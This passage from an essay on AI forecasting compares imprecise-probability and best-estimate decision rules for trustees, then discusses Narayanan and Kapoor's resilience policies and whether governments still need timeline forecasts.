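DiGiovanni had asked why Lifland used exact probability distributions to represent intuitions. If the evidence is so ambiguous that 50% is no easier to defend than 40%, DiGiovanni thinks people should hold a set of probabilities instead of picking one. On this view, they have reason to prefer one plan over another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set and better on at least one. In the example, spending everything is 19 points worse on average if p is 30% and 16 points better if p is 80%. Each plan does worse on one of these probabilities, so the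 trustees may choose either.

Greenblatt thinks that an ideal reasoner would have exact probabilities and choose the action with the best average result. Real people can't do this perfectly, but Greenblatt expects them to do better with their best estimates than with ranges. They can include the chance that their model is wrong in the estimate, which will make them more careful about actions with a large downside. Greenblatt also objected that an honest range for most big questions would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so someone who acted only when an action looked good across the whole range would never act.

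DiGiovanni replied that this was a misreading. Doing nothing has no special status under the rule, so a person who can't rank two options may take either, including the more active one. The ranges also don't always have to be so wide, especially for everyday decisions about oneself and people nearby. DiGiovanni also rejected choosing a kind of belief by how well it performs, because people should believe what their evidence supports, and that evidence doesn't always support a single number.

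For the trustees, the two views differ only when the range includes 57%. If they think the chance is between 10% and 40%, DiGiovanni and Greenblatt would both tell them to keep the reserve. If they think it is between 30% and 80%, Greenblatt's method gives an answer and DiGiovanni's doesn't, though the trustees still have to spend the money somehow. But Greenblatt's answer would flip if the best estimate moved from 55% to 60%, and nobody can defend a difference that small. Forecasters would probably help their readers more by showing the range, because readers could then check whether their decision depends on where in the range the truth lies.

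### Preparing without a date

Governments can adopt some policies without settling which model is right, because those policies are useful across a wide range of futures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. They recommended resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, later contrasted resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

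They sorted resilience policies into four groups and expected the first three to help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up the ability to respond, for example by hiring more technical experts into government
- direct protections such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers
- measures such as encouraging competition and the open release of AI models, which would help if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control

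The first three groups come close to what titotal asked for. But a government that can afford only some of them might choose early warning systems if it had three years and better training for officials if it had twenty, so a forecast would still be of some use. Resilience also helps least with a disaster that leaves no survivors, which is the kind AI 2027 is most concerned about.

The forecast matters most for the fourth group, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognised. They recommended pursuing those policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government that followed this advice would need to know what evidence should change its mind. It would also need to see that evidence in time, because nobody can take back all the copies of a model once a company has released it openly.

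Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) provide some of this evidence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, alongside work on making AI systems behave as intended. But they also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. They plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can carry out long, open-ended research projects, partly to get early warning of what AI might do. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

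Their own position includes forecasts that AI will keep improving quickly, that highly capable models will remain widely available, and that slow-moving organisations will limit how fast society changes. If the last forecast is wrong, a government that relied on resilience would have less time to adapt than it planned for. It can watch for this without predicting a date, by checking how quickly hospitals, law firms and its own departments change the way they work when a better model comes out.
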